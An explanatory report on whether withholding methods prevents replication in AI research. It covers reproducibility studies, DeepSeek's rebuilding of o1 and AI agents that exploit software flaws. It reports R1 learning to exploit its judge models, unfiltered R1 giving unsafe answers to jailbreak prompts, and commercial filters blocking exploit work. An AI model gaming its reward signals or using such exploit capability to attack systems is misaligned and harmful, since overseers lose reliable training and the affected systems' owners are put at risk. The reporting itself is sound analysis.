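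The email figures are the most striking in the table, but Raff emailed authors about only 50 papers, and these seem to have been the difficult ones. Raff reproduced 46% of them, compared with 68% of the rest. Pineau and colleagues suggest that authors may also have been more willing to reply if they knew their results would hold up. They add that large replication studies in other fields found no similar benefit from involving the original authors. Still, the answers probably did help, as answers had helped Leahy and the British laser builders.

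### Why releasing code seemed not to matter

Raff's study does not show that withholding code is pointless, because Raff did not use the authors' code and excluded any paper whose code Raff had seen before successfully reproducing it. The comparison between papers with and without released code tests whether authors who release code also write papers that are easier to reproduce without it, and it found at most a small difference.

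Dropping those papers may even have exaggerated the difference. People are most tempted to look at someone's code when they are stuck. If Raff also looked when he was stuck, dropping the papers removed some attempts that were heading for failure from the group with released code and raised that group's success rate.

### How long a reproduction takes

Someone who fails to reproduce a paper in a month may succeed after a year, and the longest effort Raff studied took four and a half years of intermittent work. Raff therefore suggested treating reproduction as a question of how long it takes, and cited the attempts then under way to rebuild GPT-2 as an example.

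Raff (2021), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, followed this up with start and finish dates for 90 of the 162 reproduced papers. The median time was 53.5 days, but the mean was 218.8 days because some papers took years. These are calendar days, during which Raff had other work, so they are a poor measure of the hours of effort.

Survival analysis is a set of methods medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, so the researchers know only that they lived at least that long. Leaving those patients out would make the average survival look too short, so the methods include them and use the partial information. Raff's version replaces death with a successful reproduction and treats the 93 failures as papers that Raff had not reproduced yet. Since Raff did not know how long each failed attempt had lasted, the analysis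 assumes 218.8 days for all of them. Using 53.5 days gave similar results.

Raff's model estimates the rate at which papers that are still unreproduced get reproduced at a given time:

rate for a paper = baseline rate at that time × multiplier for the paper's features

In the simplest version, the multiplier was 4.46 for a paper that needed one reading and 0.27 for one that needed six or more. If the two papers were otherwise alike, Raff was therefore about 16 times as likely to finish the first as the second at any given moment.

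A more flexible version of the model also linked released code with faster reproduction, although Raff had not looked at the code. Raff suspects this is because people try harder when they are confident that a result is real. That would be a small existence-proof effect, but the data cannot confirm it.

The long tail makes the delay from withholding hard to predict. If the 90 papers are typical of all 162 successes, about a third of Raff's 255 attempts succeeded within two months and more than a third never succeeded. An author who withholds code may delay replication by a few weeks or by several years, and the average of 219 days is far from both.

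The delay ends when the first team succeeds, so it also depends on how many teams are trying. If five teams work independently and each has an even chance of finishing within 53.5 days, the chance that at least one does is about 97%. But Raff's times vary between papers, not between people. If a paper is slow to reproduce because it lacks something hard to guess, all five teams will get stuck at the same place, and having five will help much less.

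### What a team could do with the code

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) used the original authors' code when they could find it. They chose the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, but excluded eight of the 30 because they could not get the data or hardware. They spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22 and did not contact the original authors.

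| What the team had | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 of 15 (33%) |

The standard for success was generous. These totals are based only on the experiments the team finished, and it finished all of them for just three papers. One of the five full successes with code relied on a single experiment out of ten. A partial success needed only one experiment to agree with the original, and in one case only one of eight did.

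The samples are also small. The 95% confidence intervals run from 49% to 97% with code and from 15% to 58% without it, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Gundersen and colleagues cite three other studies that reran experiments from shared materials and succeeded with only 25%, 26% and 32% of the papers they tried. The 86% is therefore probably too high for papers in general, even if having code does help.

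The team also listed every problem it met. In the table below, problems with negative weights were associated with failure, and those with positive weights with success.

| Source | Problem | Papers with it | Of these, not reproduced | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Covers the method but not the experiments | 5 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Code | Covers only part of the method | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Code | Poorly documented | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
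| Code | Experiment setup missing or different from the article | 2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Code | Unclear which version the authors used | 3 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Code | Compiled, so nobody can inspect it | 2 | 2 | −0.40 |
| Code | Random seeds or generators not specified | 4 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Article | Ambiguous about the method | 5 | 3 | −0.28 |
| Article | Ambiguous about the experiment | 7 | 5 | −0.27 |
| Article | Ambiguous about the implementation | 12 | 7 | −0.15 |
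| Article | Mentions several ways to do a step without choosing one | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Article | Hyperparameters online differ from those used | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Article | Hyperparameters or experiment settings missing | 6 | 2 | 0.39 |
| Article | Contains an error | 1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Data | Dataset online does not match the one described | 5 | 5 | −1.00 |
| Data | Uses an unspecified part of a dataset | 1 | 1 | −0.20 |
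| Data | Processed version not shared | 4 | 3 | −0.06 |
| Data | Division into training and test data not described | 4 | 4 | −0.82 |
| Results | Hard to compare with a reproduction | 2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Resources | Necessary hardware or software unavailable | 1 | 1 | −0.36 |

The weights come from a logistic regression, a formula that predicts success or failure from the list of problems. A large weight does not necessarily mean that a problem hindered replication. Unspecified random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) have the second-largest weight, but it is positive because the team reproduced all four papers with this problem. Leaving out the seeds cannot have helped, so the team probably noticed that they were missing only when it had code to run.

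Faults in the data descriptions were far more damaging. They came up 14 times, 13 of them in papers that the team failed to reproduce, while faults in code that the team could read came up 16 times, only once in such a paper. If the dataset online differs from the one the authors used, any figure may come out differently, and the rebuilder cannot easily tell whether the cause is the data or a mistake in the program.

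Only a paper that shares code can have poorly documented code, and the team reproduced nearly all the papers that shared it. The comparison suggests that flawed code is much better than none, though it can still hinder replication. The regression deserves little trust because it fits 20 problems to 22 papers and the team did not test it on any others.

The team could not replicate either paper that came with compiled code, and it classed both as having shared only data. Compiled code also hindered the San Diego group's work on Google's chip-placement program.

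### Reconciling the two studies

Raff disagrees with Gundersen's team about code mostly because only the team used it. Their success rates without code also differed, at 63.5% for Raff and 33% for the team. Raff had no time limit, sometimes wrote to the authors, and worked mainly on a familiar family of methods, some of which had lecture notes. Gundersen's team was limited to 40 hours per paper and had less experience with its wide range of topics. The team thinks Raff's figure is probably too high for machine learning as a whole.

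The team got no result from five of the 15 papers without code, and ran out of time on three of those. With another month, it might have reproduced some of them. Withholding code may therefore stop a generalist who has a week but only slow down a specialist who can keep going. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) say it is also unsettled whether people can reproduce social-science results without direct access to the analysis code.

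The studies also disagree about hyperparameters. Gundersen's team reproduced four of the six papers that left them out, and found no sign that sharing them helped. But six papers are too few to outweigh Raff's 255, and when authors share their code, someone rebuilding the method can often find the hyperparameters there.

### Details that authors do not know are important

A paper can look complete and still omit a detail that is essential for replication. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaChip. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared two popular algorithms, PPO and the older TRPO. PPO usually scores higher, and they traced most of its advantage to details found only in the code or treated as secondary in descriptions of the algorithm. Someone who rebuilt PPO from its main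 idea alone would have missed most of the improvement.

Henderson and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), tested how much hyperparameters, random seeds and the choice of codebase affect results. Different programs for the same algorithm could differ drastically in performance, according to a summary in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Henderson and colleagues did not identify which details caused the differences.

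Henderson and colleagues also ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes how the averages of the two groups could look like the results of different algorithms. None of the papers they reviewed had used more than five seeds. This makes a published result less useful as a target. If a rebuilder's five runs fall short, the code may have a bug, the seeds may have been unlucky, or the original authors may have been lucky with theirs.

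Finding the decisive details by experiment can take a lot of work. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports more than 250,000 experiments on five simulated control tasks. How the system chooses its actions before it has learned anything turned out to be surprisingly important. An author could easily leave that detail out of a paper without meaning to hide it, much as the laser builders did not think to mention where the capacitor sat.

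### Problems that remain after authors release code

Released code often leaves gaps too. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,553 problems that users had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub while trying to reproduce 1,149 papers from recent machine-learning conferences. It sorted the problems into four types: immediate crashes, later crashes, results that disagree with the paper, and a "silent wrong setup".

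In a silent wrong setup, the released material does not match what the paper describes, even if every program runs without an error. For example, the weights may be missing, or the settings may differ from the paper's. This was the most common type of problem in every conference track that Li and colleagues examined, at 52–59% of the reports. It is also awkward for someone rebuilding the method, because no error message shows where to look.

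The study covers only papers that had released code and received at least one such report, so it cannot show how often papers in general fail. Users may also report only the first problem they meet. Even so, the reports suggest that someone with the code may still lack the right data, weights or settings. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that missing materials also explained many of the inconclusive results when people used AI agents to test 2,226 papers from a 2026 conference.

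Li and colleagues also asked AI agents to find the problems by reading each paper and its code, without running anything. For about 90% of the papers from a 2026 conference, the best agent found something related to at least one reported problem, at an average cost of $1.26 per paper. It identified only a quarter of the individual problems exactly. Rebuilders can therefore get a cheap list of likely gaps before they pay for training, though the list will miss many of the faults that appear only when a program runs.

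### Sharing has become normal

Most empirical papers at leading AI conferences now come with code. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five of these conferences. Among the empirical papers, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. These figures may overstate what readers can use, because a paper counted as sharing code if it mentioned a link, even if the link no longer worked or the code was incomplete.

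Coakley and colleagues also estimated that the proportion of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They applied Gundersen's success rates of 86% and 33% to each year's papers rather than reproducing any themselves, so the estimate inherits the uncertainty of Gundersen's study, which covered 22 papers from 2016 or earlier.

This growing stock of public code may matter more to someone rebuilding a withheld method than any single omission, because an author can withhold a new component but not the public code around it. Public code had already helped the groups that copied GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3.

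Coakley and colleagues argue that if a paper describes an implementation well enough for others to reproduce it, releasing the code reveals no further proprietary information and only saves effort. The same reasoning applies to dangerous methods, but the PPO study shows that a description can easily look complete while omitting details needed to reproduce the method. In that case, releasing the code would reveal more than the paper does.

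### How far this applies to deliberate withholding

Deliberate withholding should prevent replication more effectively than careless omission, because the author can choose which details to remove and refuse to answer questions. Judging by these studies, the most effective details to withhold are the code, the hyperparameters and the exact description of the data. However, authors may choose badly. Gundersen and colleagues suspect that researchers often cannot tell which information matters, and someone who withheld PPO's main idea but described its "secondary" details would have revealed the source of most of its advantage.

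Papers that carelessly omit details also tend to have other faults. A paper that leaves out its learning rate may be confusing throughout or have weak experiments. If an author removed the hyperparameters from an otherwise clear paper, replication would therefore probably succeed more often than the 38% Raff found for papers without them.

The samples are also old. Raff made the last attempts in 2017, and Gundersen's papers date from 2012 to 2016. Raff reproduced 27 of 28 deep-learning papers, and suspects that free software such as PyTorch, which handles much of the routine programming, helped with papers that needed graphics chips. Such software has improved since, and AI agents can now write much of the remaining code. But in a 2021 analysis, Raff found that reproduction times had been increasing since 2005, so newer methods may be harder to copy.

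The biggest difference may be what counts as success. Raff wanted to confirm at least three-quarters of a paper's claims, but a misuser may need only a rough version. In Gundersen's study, the team fully reproduced one paper in 15 with data alone, but five in 15 if a single matching experiment counted as success.

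## OpenAI's o1: rebuilding a reasoning model whose training method was undisclosed

The papers in those studies were at least written to explain a method. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, but OpenAI described its training in only a few sentences. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well in mathematics, and published a detailed account of how it had trained the model. Other groups had pursued more complicated designs that turned out to be unnecessary. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If that is right, R1 is weaker evidence that a description alone is enough to rebuild a model.

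### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's reasoning ability to large-scale reinforcement learning, which "teaches the model how to think productively using its chain of thought", the text in which it reasons step by step before answering. OpenAI said that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when stuck. Two graphs showed o1's accuracy rising steadily, one as OpenAI used more computing power for this training and the other as o1 had more time to think.

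The graphs used AIME, a contest for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. On the 2024 problems, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o got 9% right with one attempt at each. o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released that day, got 45%, and o1 got 74%. The problems and answers are public, so anyone trying to rebuild o1 could run the same test.

OpenAI withheld o1's training algorithm, training data and weights. It also hid the model's raw chains of thought and showed users a summary instead, although the announcement included a few raw examples from o1-preview. It gave reasons only for hiding the chains. OpenAI hoped to monitor them for signs of problems such as the model manipulating a user. This would work only if OpenAI did not train the model to make its thoughts presentable, and it did not want to show users thoughts without that training. It also cited user experience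 and competitive advantage. Hiding the chains helps protect that advantage because a rival could use them to train its own model. OpenAI did not cite fear that people would misuse the training method.

### From o1-preview to R1

On 20 November, ten weeks after the announcement, DeepSeek (2024) released R1-Lite-Preview and reported that it matched o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems. It also published a graph of AIME scores rising with the length of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's graphs had in effect made this pattern a second target for rebuilders, since a model could reach the right score without showing it. QwQ-32B-Preview, a smaller model that Alibaba released in late 2024, scored 50% on AIME in DeepSeek's later comparison.

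In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The table compares the December 2024 version of o1 with R1 and with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without worked examples of reasoning.

| Test | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
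| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2061 | 1444 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.3% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, but it knew fewer facts and was worse at editing code. On AIME 2025, R1 got 75% and o1 got 80%. Those problems came out after R1's training, so memorised answers do not explain the mathematics scores.

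A model comparable to o1-preview in mathematics appeared ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and one comparable to o1 after about four months.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from V3-Base, its own 671-billion-parameter model, which had so far learned only to continue text. DeepSeek trained it on problems whose answers a program could check. A mathematics answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, and computer code had to pass a set of tests. The model received a second reward for marking its reasoning off from its final answer, but DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself.

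The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the training compared each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and count only the reward for correctness. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the text of the correct answers slightly more likely and that of the wrong ones slightly less likely. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem counts for more. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. Two further terms limit how much the model can change in one update and how far it can drift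 from a recent copy of itself.

DeepSeek calls this group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It needs less computation than PPO, the algorithm whose unreported details Engstrom and colleagues had studied. PPO needs a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a half-written answer, which is hard when the model may later revise its reasoning. On one mathematics test, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's settings was 0.95, the default in most public PPO programs, but nearly as well when it was 1.0. Someone rebuilding o1 with PPO could easily have blamed the whole approach for poor results caused by the default setting.

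R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 answers per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of either.

Model size also affected whether the training worked. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeatedly failed to improve on AIME. It saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion or more. A team limited to small models might have tried the right method and dropped it.

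R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese, and was poor at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek dealt with this in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of readable examples. To make them, it selected correct answers from R1-Zero, which human annotators and another DeepSeek model then rewrote.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
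3. It collected about 600,000 correct pieces of reasoning from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned on both.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, this time with additional models that judged helpfulness and harmlessness. It used these judges only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit them.

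The AIME score fell to 59% after the first stage and finished at 79.8%, two points above R1-Zero's. On ArenaHard, a test of responses to general requests, the score rose from 53.6 to 92.3. The later stages also helped with programming, but nearly all of the ability in mathematics came from R1-Zero's much simpler training, so someone who wanted to rebuild only that ability could have skipped the other stages.

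### False trails

OpenAI had not disclosed what it rewarded o1 for, or whether o1 searched through alternative solutions. Accuracy that rises with thinking time fits at least two designs. The model might write one long chain of thought and correct itself along the way. Alternatively, a separate program might explore a tree of partial solutions, extending the promising branches and abandoning the others. AlphaGo had used one such method, Monte Carlo tree search. A tree search needs a way to judge unfinished solutions, and researchers already had one in process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning.

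Many people trying to rebuild o1 chose tree-based methods. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) described their first four weeks of work. They built reasoning trees and a model to score the steps, then turned the trees into 327 training examples that included wrong turns and corrections. A model trained on these examples scored about eight percentage points higher on MATH problems than one trained on direct solutions, and the team thought they had decoded the most crucial part of o1. In December, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) published *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for reproducing o1 that made search one of its four components and recommended frequent rewards during the reasoning. They used OpenAI's example chains to list six habits that a rebuilt model should have, such as proposing alternatives and evaluating its own work. Those habits did appear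 in R1-Zero, which was trained without a tree.

DeepSeek had tried both ideas and reported that neither worked well for large-scale training. With process reward models, it was hard to define a step or tell whether it was correct, and the model could easily find ways to score well without reasoning well. Tree search was difficult because text has far more possible continuations than a board game. When DeepSeek limited how far each branch could grow, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a network to judge partial answers, and DeepSeek could not train one accurate enough for the model to keep improving.

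Readers could infer the correct approach from OpenAI's announcement. *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, argued from it that o1 used no explicit search and had instead learned to search within its chain of thought. But the announcement didn't include enough detail to confirm this, and readers tended to favor more elaborate methods they knew from the existing literature.

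R1 shows that a simple design is enough to match o1 in mathematics, but not that o1 uses that design. R1, the first successful reconstruction, did not need tree search, though tree search may still prove useful. Researchers have continued to develop tree-based training for reasoning models, for example in *TreeRL* (2025) and *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026).

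### Did rivals learn from o1's outputs?

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, lets a developer imitate a rival's model without knowing how it was trained. In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), from the same group as Qin, fine-tuned a public 72-billion-weight mathematics model on tens of thousands of o1's answers. The resulting model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini, a smaller model in the o1 series. It therefore roughly matched o1-preview on this test, ten weeks after o1's release.

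Hiding the raw chains of thought had not prevented distillation, though Huang and colleagues noted that it made careful prompting necessary. They withheld the full details of their own procedure, citing OpenAI's terms of use. They also described undisclosed distillation as widespread among people claiming to have replicated o1. If so, some of the quick successes of late 2024 are weak evidence of how easy the training method was to work out.

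OpenAI made the same charge against DeepSeek but offered no public proof at the time. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had seen evidence of distillation, which its terms of use forbid. *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, repeated the accusation. According to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative*, Microsoft's security researchers saw large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024 and believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek.

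DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company told referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It said the model's knowledge ended in July 2024 at the latest, two months before o1 came out, so those answers should have come from older models.

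DeepSeek also reported using reinforcement learning alone to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Alibaba had released it in August 2024, before o1 came out, so it could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The method therefore works without o1's outputs, though these scores are far below o1's.

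DeepSeek's best evidence is R1-Zero, which it says was trained with only problems and a check on its answers. If so, copied reasoning could not have entered that training, and the model still came within two points of o1 on AIME. Even if DeepSeek had secretly used o1's answers in the later stages of R1's training, they could explain little of R1's ability in mathematics. But this argument relies on DeepSeek's own account, and the company has not published its training data. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told the magazine that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed the recipe was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it.

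The public evidence does not settle whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs, but it shows that a capable laboratory would not have needed them. They would have made a large difference to a weaker team. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight model in two ways, and it scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from R1. An author who withholds a training method but sells access to the model still supplies outputs that others can use to train a copy.

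### How quickly the method spread

DeepSeek's speed surprised people. *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a forum post from the day R1-Lite-Preview appeared, says its writer had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind. The four months look less surprising given that DeepSeek's researchers had already published GRPO and had a large base model, which cost about $6 million to build. According to Scientific American, turning this model into R1 cost only about $294,000 more. The groups that rebuilt GPT-3 had to pay for nearly everything from the start, and Meta took 23 months.

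It is also unclear how much OpenAI's announcement helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek's paper does not say when work on R1 began, so the company may have been working toward the same result before September 2024.

After DeepSeek published its method, other laboratories no longer had to reconstruct one. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". Sun told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025. In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) reported that its MAI-Thinking-1 had scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 without distillation from any other company's model. R1's method had been public for 17 months by then, so this is evidence of how a published method spreads. The ten weeks and four months of DeepSeek's own work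 are better evidence of how an undisclosed method spreads, but they come from a single, unusually well-prepared company.

R1 was also easier to misuse than o1. People had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September 2025, and anyone who runs it privately can leave out the filter that DeepSeek uses to screen conversations on its own service. When DeepSeek tested the models with prompts designed to get around their safety training, R1 without the filter gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 12.1% for o1.

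## AI hacking research published without prompts or vulnerability details

In April 2024 four researchers reported that an AI agent could attack systems through known software flaws, but they withheld the agent's prompt. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It withheld the model and the details of nearly all the flaws. Both groups were worried about misuse, unlike most of the companies that withheld reasoning models or chip designs. Withholding the prompt probably protected very little, but withholding the details of a flaw does protect people while someone writes the fix.

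### A prompt withheld at OpenAI's request

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or series of steps that uses it. Once the developer knows about a flaw and has had time to write a fix, or patch, a short description usually appears in a public catalogue called the CVE database. Many systems remain unpatched for weeks or longer.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested an AI agent on 15 known flaws in open-source software, which they reproduced on isolated machines. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 and had a web browser, a terminal, a file editor and web search. When they gave it the public description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts, though only 40% of individual attempts worked. Without the descriptions, it identified the right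 flaw in five cases but exploited only one (7%). GPT-3.5 and eight models with public weights exploited none, even with the descriptions.

Fang and colleagues named the public framework they used, listed the tools, and reported that the whole agent took 91 lines of code. The prompt was 1,056 tokens long, or a page or two, and encouraged the agent to be creative and not give up. They withheld its text because OpenAI, which had seen the findings before publication, asked them to. They offered to share the prompt on request and cited OpenAI's own GPT-3 paper as a precedent for leaving out details on ethical grounds.

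In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) objected that the agent might have looked up the answers. Rohlf found simple public exploits for 11 of the flaws, all linked from the flaws' entries in the National Vulnerability Database. GPT-4 failed when Rohlf gave it one of the descriptions without web search, because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained.

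The gap between 87% and 7% does not answer this objection, because an agent given the description knows what to search for as well as which flaw to attack. Rohlf could have settled the question by reading logs of the agent's searches or rerunning it with search switched off, but Fang and colleagues had released no code or outputs. Their agent seemed to do much better than one that Mary Phuong and colleagues had recently tested. They guessed that the prompt was the main reason, but could not check because the details of Phuong's agent were not public either.

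So withholding the prompt made the result harder to check, and it is hard to see whom it protected. According to Rohlf, attackers could already find most of the exploits with a search engine. If Fang and colleagues are right, an attacker needed a free framework, about 90 lines of code and a page or two of instructions. The attacker could keep rewording the instructions until an attack on a test machine worked. Rohlf thought that releasing everything would have put nobody at risk and that defenders should assume attackers already had similar tools.

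### Later models needed less prompting

Researchers have since built public benchmarks for this kind of work, so outsiders no longer have to rely on private tests. Wang, Schiller and colleagues built the largest one for exploits, *ExploitGym* (2026), from 898 patched flaws in ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome, and the Linux kernel. They gave each agent the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, then two hours to write an exploit that ran code without permission. The researchers blocked web search, and a second AI model checked that each exploit used the intended flaw.

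All the models received the same prompt, which briefly described the environment and the goal, but Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions. The table shows how many flaws each model exploited with standard defences switched off, and how many of those it could still exploit with the defences on.

| Model | Defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
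| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

These scores are not comparable with GPT-4's 87% because the flaws are much harder to exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the benchmark creators' estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this kind of attack.

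Given the same prompt, GPT-5.5 exploited 30 times as many flaws as GLM-5.1. Wang and colleagues did not compare short prompts with long ones, and they acknowledge that tailored instructions might raise the scores. But a strong model no longer needs an elaborate prompt to do well, so withholding a prompt now conceals less than it did when Fang and colleagues withheld theirs in 2024.

Models have also become less dependent on the description. In 2025, Anthropic and its collaborators created SCONE-bench, a benchmark of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The model has to find the flaw itself and then steal the funds in a simulation. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, given eight attempts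 at each. This is only a rough sign of progress since GPT-4's 7% in the 2024 study, because that study used a different kind of target.

Private tooling can still help a weaker model. On ExploitBench, another 2026 benchmark, Mythos Preview gained full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine with 21 of 41 flaws. The only other model to gain full control succeeded with two, and only when it ran inside a proprietary agent program.

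The main obstacle for an ordinary user of a commercial model is now lack of permission. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests under programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off their safety filters for approved researchers. When they turned OpenAI's filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Anyone can run GLM-5.1 privately without such filters, as they can DeepSeek's R1, but GLM-5.1 was the weakest model in the test.

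ExploitGym could also help measure how much each withheld detail matters, because its creators can remove the description or the triggering input separately and see how far the scores fall. Their main results leave out only the patch, however, so they do not yet show the effect of removing either one.

### What Anthropic withheld about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

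Anthropic also withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because the software's developers had not yet patched them. It promised to publish the documents behind the flaws it mentioned once the disclosure process was over, at most 135 days (90 plus a further 45) after reporting each one. Delaying publication in this way is common in security research. Wang and colleagues likewise used only patched flaws in ExploitGym, and said they would withhold any new ones until a patch was out or 90 days had passed.

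Anthropic was much more open about its search method. It ran each program on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. To spread out the search, it gave each copy of the model a different file to focus on, starting with those the model had rated most promising. Another copy then checked the reports. Outsiders could quickly rebuild this set-up, which Anthropic says it had also used with earlier models, but they could not rebuild the model itself.

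Readers could not verify claims about secret flaws, so Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic commitments to 15 documents, each of which describes a flaw or contains an exploit. Each commitment is a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or produce a different file with the same hash. When Anthropic publishes a document, readers can recompute its hash and confirm that Anthropic already had that exact document in April.

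Until then, the strings prove nothing about what the documents contain. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. A zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, can show that a secret result works without revealing it. The commitments also cover only a handful of the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported.

Better evidence came from people who saw the reports. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects by 22 May. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 (91%) to be real, but nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119.

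### Public models and the disclosed flaws

Anthropic did describe a few patched flaws in full, and two security companies used them to test whether other models could have found the same flaws. Both companies sell AI tools for finding flaws, so they had a commercial interest in showing that a restricted model was unnecessary.

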